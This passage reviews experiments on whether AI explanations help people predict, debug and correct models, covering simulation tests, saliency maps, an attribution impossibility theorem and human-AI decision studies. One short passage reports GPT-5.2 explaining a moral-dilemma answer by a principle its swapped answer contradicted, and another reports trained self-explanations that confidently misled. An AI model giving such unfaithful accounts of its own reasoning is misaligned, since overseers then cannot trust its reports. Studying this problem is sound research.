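The new inputs come without explanations, so explanations can't give away the answer. The first two phases serve as the no-explanation control. The model is right on half of the inputs, so always guessing the true label scores 50%. Students must answer every item, because letting them skip some would favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.

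In both rounds of the counterfactual simulation test, students see an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered copy of the input, and they predict the model's output for the copy. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original prediction. For half of the altered copies, the model makes the same prediction as it did for the original input.

Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Prototype is a network that classifies an input by its most similar stored example and shows that example. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that flips the prediction. Composite combines the other four. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second method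 and dataset, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first two columns divide the responses by dataset, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
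| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the changes for LIME on census records (p = .014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = .032) are significant at the .05 level.

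An explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the model, as one film review shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered copy, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the prediction flipped to negative. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive prediction, but that rule doesn't cover a review without the word. LIME had listed the three changed words, but with weights below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, so students had no reason to think that changing them would matter. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 students got this item right.

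### What the numbers can support

The table contains 20 comparisons. If no method had any effect, the expected number of results below .05 would be 20 × .05 = 1, even though the columns share the same responses. The table has two, which is not many more. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .05 / 20 = .0025, and neither result comes close. The correction is strict when comparisons overlap, but even correcting for only the five comparisons in a single column would require p < .01. Hase and Bansal overstate the evidence when they call these two improvements clear.

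The null results are just as uncertain. Their 95% intervals extend about 8 to 13 points in each direction. The interval for Composite's change on film reviews runs from −7.3 to +14.9 points, which includes real harm and a larger benefit than any the study measured. Each half-width is about 1.96 standard errors, and a study needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, here 11 to 19 points, to detect it four times out of five. If every method raised accuracy by 5 points, this experiment would usually have failed to detect the gains. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals.

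The fixed order of the phases is another weakness. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that everyone went through the unexplained phases first, so seeing the same examples again could improve accuracy by itself. All five changes in the counterfactual column are positive, as are nine of the ten in the dataset columns. Either practice or slightly helpful explanations would produce this pattern.

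Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Ratings did not predict whether students got the counterfactual items right. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the interval for the change in expected accuracy was −2.9 to +5.2 points on film reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 on census records, so a modest relationship is still possible. LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both datasets, but Composite's measured benefit on census records was a third of a point. This is a reason to distrust evaluations based only on which explanation people prefer.

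### Saliency maps, and where explanations helped

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared separate groups with and without saliency maps, so practice in one condition could not affect performance in the other. The 64 participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw LRP saliency maps for those 12 examples, but never for the photo they were judging.

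Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1% (p = .045), a difference of less than one photo in 14. The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of the features named by the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% in the other group. The maps did not change participants' confidence.

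Participants in both groups did worst on the network's mistakes. They correctly predicted 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They expected the network to be right on 67.3% of these photos, but it was right on only 42.9%. People seem to assume the network will give the true label when they have little other information, and the maps did not prevent this.

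The clearest positive result comes from Colin and colleagues, who recruited 1,150 people online. Each person saw one condition, with about 30 people per condition in each of three tasks. Participants studied five photos with the network's predictions, predicted its output on seven new photos without explanations, and repeated this twice. One control group saw no heat maps. Another saw heat maps computed from the photo without the network, in case any heat map makes people pay closer attention.

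In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. It had misclassified half of the photos, so knowing the animals did not help. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Maps made without the network | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| GradCAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

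GradCAM's advantage over no explanation was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p < .001), so it does not share the weakness of Hase and Bansal's two results. Gains were smaller in the second task, telling apart the leaves of two plant families. The plain gradient did best, with 83.2%, 88.7% and 82.4% against 70.1%, 76.8% and 78.6% without explanations. In the third task, telling kit foxes from red foxes, no method helped.

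Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show which part of an image a network uses, but not what information it uses from that part. Knowing the location was enough in the husky and wolf task, but when the task is to tell apart two similar foxes, a map that highlights the ears does not show which property of the ears matters. Three tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but it fits the cat and horse study, where maps taught people to name body parts but barely helped them predict the network's output.

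Explanations of a model's general behaviour may help people more than explanations of single outputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect fake hotel reviews and asked people to edit reviews so that the model became less confident. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task. For a classifier based on BERT, popular explanations of single predictions helped no more than having no explanation. But people could manipulate the classifier effectively when they had word weights from a linear model trained to imitate it. In the apartment-price experiments described in the next section, seeing a small linear model's weights also helped participants predict its outputs.

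### An impossibility theorem

Some attributions do not contain the information that a simulation test asks for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a reference distribution.
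- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give to its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or LIME.

It concerns how the model's output depends on one feature j near its current value, within xⱼ ± δ, and it makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over this range, and the reference distribution puts some weight outside it. Second, for each behaviour under consideration, the class of possible models contains every model that behaves that way within the range and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption when the behaviour is piecewise linear.

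Now take any two behaviours, such as rising or falling with the feature. A user sees only the attributions for x and decides, by any rule, which behaviour the model has. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

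Tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions gives exactly 1.

Two invented models of pneumonia risk show why. Both use only age, and both predict a risk of 10% at 60, the reference patient's age, and 15% at 80. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of +5 points for an 80-year-old. In one model, risk rises by 0.25 points a year, while in the other it rises to 20% at age 70 and then falls by half a point a year. For an 82-year-old, the first model predicts 15.5% and the second 14%. A user who sees "+5" cannot tell whether two more years would raise or lower the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rich class of models always contains such pairs, because any behaviour near x is compatible with any attribution value.

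Either the gradient at age 80 or the predictions for an 82-year-old would be enough to distinguish these two models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries when the question is specific, though they can take many evaluations. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach over 90% sensitivity with no false alarms.

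The theorem explains less about the null results than it might seem to, because neither Hase and Bansal nor Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a method it covers. Colin and colleagues did test one, integrated gradients, which significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the least favourable model in a huge class and a user who sees one set of attributions. The participants saw 15 photos with maps and predictions from a single trained network, so they could look for patterns across the maps. Training also doesn't produce every network that is mathematically possible. The theorem exempts linear models, which most attribution methods identify correctly.

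The theorem shows that completeness and linearity alone don't guarantee that a positive attribution means the output would rise with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also found this failure in practice. They trained networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. No people took part, so human error can't explain these results.

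### Language models as predictors

Because user studies are slow and expensive, researchers have started to use language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two phases, as in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. The predictor sees a question, another model's answer and an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with both people and language models as predictors.

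Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. The questions came from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each altered question was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, and there were 7,000 pairs. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, predicted the answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

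(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues present this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But most of the gain remained when they substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The largest drop was in the GPT-5 family, where this share fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. By this comparison, only about 5% to 12% of the benefit depends on a model explaining itself. The rest could come from any sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

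Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found less benefit from explanations. The original explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

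A language model may also make little use of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classifiers for six text datasets, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies labelled by profession. Four language models with up to about 15 billion parameters acted as predictors. A full prompt contained 20 examples with the classifier's outputs and some form of explanation, and the predictor then had to predict the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, and the test was repeated with 50 random selections.

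In the simplest version, the predictor got only a task description and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must also match at least (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably language models and classifiers misclassify many of the same texts. A predictor can therefore still raise its score by making the same mistakes as the classifier, even when the test is balanced by correctness, as Hase and Bansal's was, to remove the advantage of knowing the right answers.

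Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four predictors, but the effect reversed for Llama-3.1-8B. Poor explanations could score as well as good ones. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it, and both averaged .712. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier, even where the predictor disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

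Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but it again allows explanations to reveal the answer. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that gives only the real class behind each label and nothing about how the classifier works. It beat every real method of its type. They recommend including it as a baseline whenever a test hides the class names, and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes and on tasks that language models cannot already solve. The gains from explanations were clearest on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors did worse without explanations. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might make more use of the explanations.

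## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

A person who can predict a model's output may still not notice when that output is wrong, which they must do to correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured both abilities in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants. They tested a very simple kind of explanation, a linear model with its coefficients shown.

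### Pricing apartments with a visible or a hidden model

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. One version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added terms for six more features, such as bedrooms and distance from the subway. Each version explained 82% of the variation in prices. For each version, some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction, which made four groups. A fifth group worked without a model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. With one exception described below, the experimenters chose apartments for which the two versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

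In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these apartments were ordinary, and the 2021 version of the paper gives the average results for them:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
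|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

A model with two visible coefficients was much easier for people to predict (p < .001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also expected people to follow this model more closely than the hidden one with eight features, but they found no significant difference (p = .5). The two-feature model's average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, and every group would have done better by copying it. Having a model reduced people's errors by $83,000 to $99,000, and how it was presented made little difference.

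The last two apartments exposed a flaw in the formula, which adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature version predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature version $1.10 million, the only case in which their predictions differed. Apartment 12 was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, for which the two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

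Participants who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its price for apartment 12 than participants with a hidden model (p = .003), even though the coefficients show where that price comes from. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The published test statistics imply that seeing the coefficients reduced people's distance from the model's price by about 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect.

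On apartment 11, the distance between people's predictions and the model's did not differ significantly with coefficient visibility, but people who saw the coefficients made larger errors about the real price, by about 0.36 standard deviations (p < .001). All four groups with a model also did worse on this apartment than the group without one. The two measures can give different results because distance from the model ignores direction, so someone who raised a price that was already too high scored the same as someone who lowered it by the same amount. Error against the real price is therefore a better measure of correction.

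The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case unfamiliar New York prices had confused participants. The results were similar. When people could see the model's two coefficients, their guesses of its predictions were off by $12,000 on average, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. They again followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. On apartment 12, the harm from visible coefficients was larger than before, at about 0.34 standard deviations (p < .001).

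The two-coefficient display produced the best predictions of the model's output, but people who could see coefficients were worse at correcting the model's errors. A researcher who had tested only simulatability would have recommended showing the coefficients.

### Was information overload the cause?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. Participants' own guesses about the model's prediction may also have acted as an anchor, because in the first two experiments each guess stayed on the screen while the participant set a price. People who could simulate the model well guessed high, while people with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

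The third experiment changed both conditions at once. A thousand new participants priced all twelve apartments before learning about any model. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their prices, with their first price on the screen. Showing the model's coefficients no longer significantly reduced how much participants corrected its predictions for either unusual apartment (p = .337 and p = .847). This result fits the overload account, because pricing the apartments first made people look at them, but it also fits the anchoring account.

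This experiment also used another measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of 0.5. By this measure too, people did not follow the simple visible model more than the hidden model with eight features (p = .205). Labeling the hidden model "Model" or "Human Expert" made no difference either.

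A pilot for this experiment found a benefit from showing coefficients. Participants priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those shown two coefficients gave initial estimates closer to the model's than other participants did. They had probably learned the formula from earlier apartments and begun to use it themselves.

The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. Its 800 participants all used the two-feature model and never guessed its prediction, so no such guess could act as an anchor. Half of them saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The unusual apartments were the 726-square-foot one and a new one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. This time the measure accounted for direction.

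| Effect of visible coefficients on correction | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | less correction, p < .001 | no difference, p = .996 |
| 350 square feet | less correction, p < .001 | not significant, p = .101 |

The harm appeared again without the message, so anchoring on a simulated prediction cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people were better at correcting the model's errors overall, and the harm disappeared for the first apartment. The evidence from the second apartment is weaker. The effect of visible coefficients fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the test statistics. With about 200 people in each group, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

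The results support the idea that visible coefficients drew attention away from the apartment, but "overload" may be the wrong word, since two coefficients and a constant are not much to take in. If the amount of information were the problem, eight coefficients should have reduced correction clearly more than two, but the number of features had no strong effect. Seeing the sum worked out may instead make a high price look justified. The message telling people to take the layout into account would counteract that too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not measure what people looked at, so the experiments do not show which explanation is right.

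Their practical suggestions don't depend on the answer. They propose that software warn users about unusual cases, that users make their own estimate first, and that the model's internals stay hidden until a user asks for them. They tested only laypeople, with one kind of model and one kind of decision.

The coefficients helped the experimenters. They saw from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, so they designed the apartments with too many bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. But they were examining the whole model for a weakness, while each participant was trying to price one apartment.

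### Deciding whether a model is fit to sell

Saliency maps are often supposed to help with debugging, which means examining a whole model for faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether the maps revealed them, first by calculation and then with people.

To create one fault, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They used SSIM, as in the randomization tests, to compare the network's attribution maps with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. Thirteen of the fifteen attribution methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with about zero for unrelated noise. The other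 two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. All fifteen scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, but this was a more lenient test because they built that reference from each method's own map of the empty background.

The maps were little use for finding mislabelled training images. The experimenters flipped 10% of the labels and compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network trained on the same image with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method, so the map gave almost no sign that the label was wrong.

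Influence functions, a different type of explanation, did better here. They estimate how much each training example affects the model's error on a given input. Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by how much each one affected the model's error on that same image. They had to check 11% of the training set on average to reach a mislabelled image, compared with about half when searching in random order. They tried only 50 examples and call the result preliminary. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recommends scoring such tests by how many planted errors people find and how much the model improves once they correct the labels.

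In the user study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photos of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and an attribution map made with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the model was ready to sell from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Of the five models, one was normal, one had a randomized last layer, one had been trained on random labels, one had learned to recognise each breed by its background, and one was tested on breeds that were not in its training data.

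Participants firmly rejected the models with a random layer, random labels or unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the wrong breed names as their reason, and rarely the maps. This was sensible, since anyone who recognises a pug can tell that a model labelling it a Great Pyrenees is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely on the maps more when they cannot judge the labels themselves.

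The model that relied on backgrounds is more informative, because it can name the breed correctly as long as each dog appears in its usual scene. These are the average ratings:

| Map | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants did not reject this model as decisively as the others, and that some would still have sold it. But with gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the ratings fell by more than a point and a half. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. The type of map therefore seems to have affected the ratings, even though with each type most participants noted that the maps highlighted something unexpected.

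The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from the maps. Participants could have become suspicious because every beagle was standing in a canyon. Ratings are also a limited measure of debugging, because a person can distrust a model without knowing what is wrong with it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes a more demanding test, in which participants suggest changes to the model's input features or mark errors in its explanations. The experimenters then retrain the model using this feedback and measure how much its accuracy improves.

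### Suspected and unsuspected faults

In the calculations for the 2020 study, the experimenters knew where the fault was and checked whether the map highlighted it. An engineer who receives a finished model doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this difference in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data, like the sky behind the birds, that predicts the label but has no real connection to it.

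The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a signal to the images of one class, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the signal. They called a network faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

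The team then made maps of images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the SSIM for a network that relied on the tag and for a normal one:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
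| Knee X-rays, faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but also when the network ignores it, so an engineer who sees a highlighted tag cannot conclude that the network uses it. On the dog photos, the gradient map of the normal network was closer to the ideal tag-only map than the faulty network's was. Guided backpropagation, which did badly in the randomization tests, was the best method at highlighting the tag when the network relied on it. For the blurred background, none of the four methods scored above 0.35 on any dataset, even on faulty networks.

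An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains one. Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps from faulty and normal networks were only weakly similar on images without the tag (0.32 to 0.42), so the fault may have left some trace. But the engineer has no normal network for comparison, and a difference in the map of a hand wouldn't suggest that a hospital tag was the cause.

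Two other types of explanation have the same limitation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes only when someone supplied images of them, and its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the fault. Influence functions brought up tagged training images if the user asked about a tagged image. The team also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

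Confirming a suspected fault is the easier task, and engineers need an explanation least for it. Someone who suspects the tag can paste it onto other images and count how many answers change, which is how the experimenters established which networks were faulty. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query, and it doesn't produce the false alarms in the table. An explanation would be most valuable for suggesting a fault that nobody had thought of.

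To test this with people, the team asked 200 participants to rate models for deployment on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters told one group about the possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Unlike the 2020 study, this one had a no-explanation control. These are the median ratings:

| | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
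|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only participants who rejected the faulty model were those who knew what to look for and had TCAV explanations. The results for participants who had not been told what to look for are slightly more favourable than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that no method was effective for them. All three types of explanation lowered these participants' median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With influence functions, the normal model also got a 3, so those explanations may just have made people more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was lower for the faulty model than for the normal one, but a 3 on this scale means hesitation, and a hesitant tester might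 still approve the model.

The two papers also cite other discouraging studies. The 2020 paper mentions user studies by Chu and colleagues and by Shen and Huang that cast doubt on whether attributions help people deal with a model's wrong predictions. The 2022 paper cites a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which attributions helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did.

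The best-known evidence that explanations help people catch errors comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Colin and colleagues also had success with GradCAM on images of huskies and wolves.

These successes are compatible with the failures because the faults were of different kinds. Snow fills a large part of a photo, and anyone who sees it highlighted can say what it is and why it shouldn't matter. The pasted backgrounds in the 2020 study were similar, and the maps worked best for that fault. A hospital tag is just as easy to recognise, but it may be missing from the images the engineer inspects. With a blurred background, a heat map can only mark the area, so a person who sees the area behind a dog highlighted can't tell whether the network is using the scenery or the blur.

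## Experiments on decisions made with a model's advice

Someone who works with a model has to decide one case at a time, whereas an engineer can inspect many cases before approving the model. For each case, the model recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and the person accepts it or chooses another. Complementary performance means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Overreliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. Experimenters usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept.

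Explanations can improve accuracy while making overreliance worse. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives advice on 100 choices between two options and is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so they make 74 correct decisions. Explanations raise these rates to 90% and 60%. People then make 80 correct decisions, but they accept wrong advice in 12 cases instead of 10.

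| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 80 |

People make six more correct decisions, but they now reject only 40% of the AI's errors, down from 50%. In general, for choices between two options,

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is how often people accept right advice and b is how often they accept wrong advice. Raising a and b by the same amount d changes accuracy by (2p − 1)d. If the AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes people more compliant will therefore raise accuracy, even if it tells them nothing about which answers are wrong.

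The people in this example still do no better than the AI, since accepting all its advice would also give 80 correct decisions. To beat it, they would have to catch more wrong answers than they reject right ones. Without explanations they catch 10 and reject 16, and with explanations they catch 8 and reject 8. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average performance with and without AI cannot distinguish synergy from people simply adopting the AI's answers. It proposes a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty, user ability and the AI's performance alone.

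### An AI about as accurate as its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) listed eight earlier experiments on AI advice that came with explanations. None of them showed complementary performance, in which people and the AI together do better than either alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so using only the AI would have been most accurate.

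Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The three tasks were classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The AI scored 84%, 84% and 65% on the items the team selected. The team recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 people in each condition.

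Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted either words that supported the predicted sentiment or words for both sentiments in different colours. An "adaptive" version highlighted both sentiments only when the AI's confidence was low. One of the researchers also selected phrases by hand, in case LIME's highlights were too poor to help. The LSAT explanations were short written arguments, including plausible ones that the researchers composed for wrong answers.

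In the main experiment, accuracy on beer reviews was 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone, but 89% for people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. On the other two tasks, people given this information also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. With LIME highlights for the predicted sentiment, for example, accuracy on beer reviews was 88% (p = .24).

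The overall change was small, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to discount its advice. In a sample of written responses, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

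The confidence score was also hard to improve on. In each review task, the AI got 8 of the 50 reviews wrong, and 7 of those 8 were in the half where its confidence was lowest. A participant who read only that half carefully could still have caught all but one error. This was possible because the team had first corrected the AI's poorly calibrated confidence scores. Explanations might add more where confidence is less informative, but the experiment did not test that.

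As in the simulation experiments, people's opinions were a poor guide to their performance. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the hand-selected adaptive highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### What the meta-analyses compare

Three meta-analyses pool experiments of this kind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included 9 articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included 27. Both covered classification tasks in which the advice came with an explanation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on human-AI combinations, with or without explanations.

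Each effect size is a difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation. The meta-analyses compare the combined performance of people and AI with different alternatives:

| | Unaided people | People with unexplained AI advice | Better of person and AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | +0.59 | +0.07 | |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | +0.64 | | −0.23 |
| Haag | +0.52 | +0.09 | |

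Only the middle column isolates the effect of explanations. The gains over unaided people also include the effect of the AI's answers, and a hospital or bank could get most of those gains without explanations.

Schemmer and colleagues' estimate of the effect of explanations is too uncertain to rule out either a modest benefit or harm. Its 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.30, and they expect the true effects in other studies to range from −0.59 to 0.74. They also counted a confidence score as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues showed confidence to everyone who had the AI's help, so their experiment could not contribute to this comparison of AI help with and without explanations.

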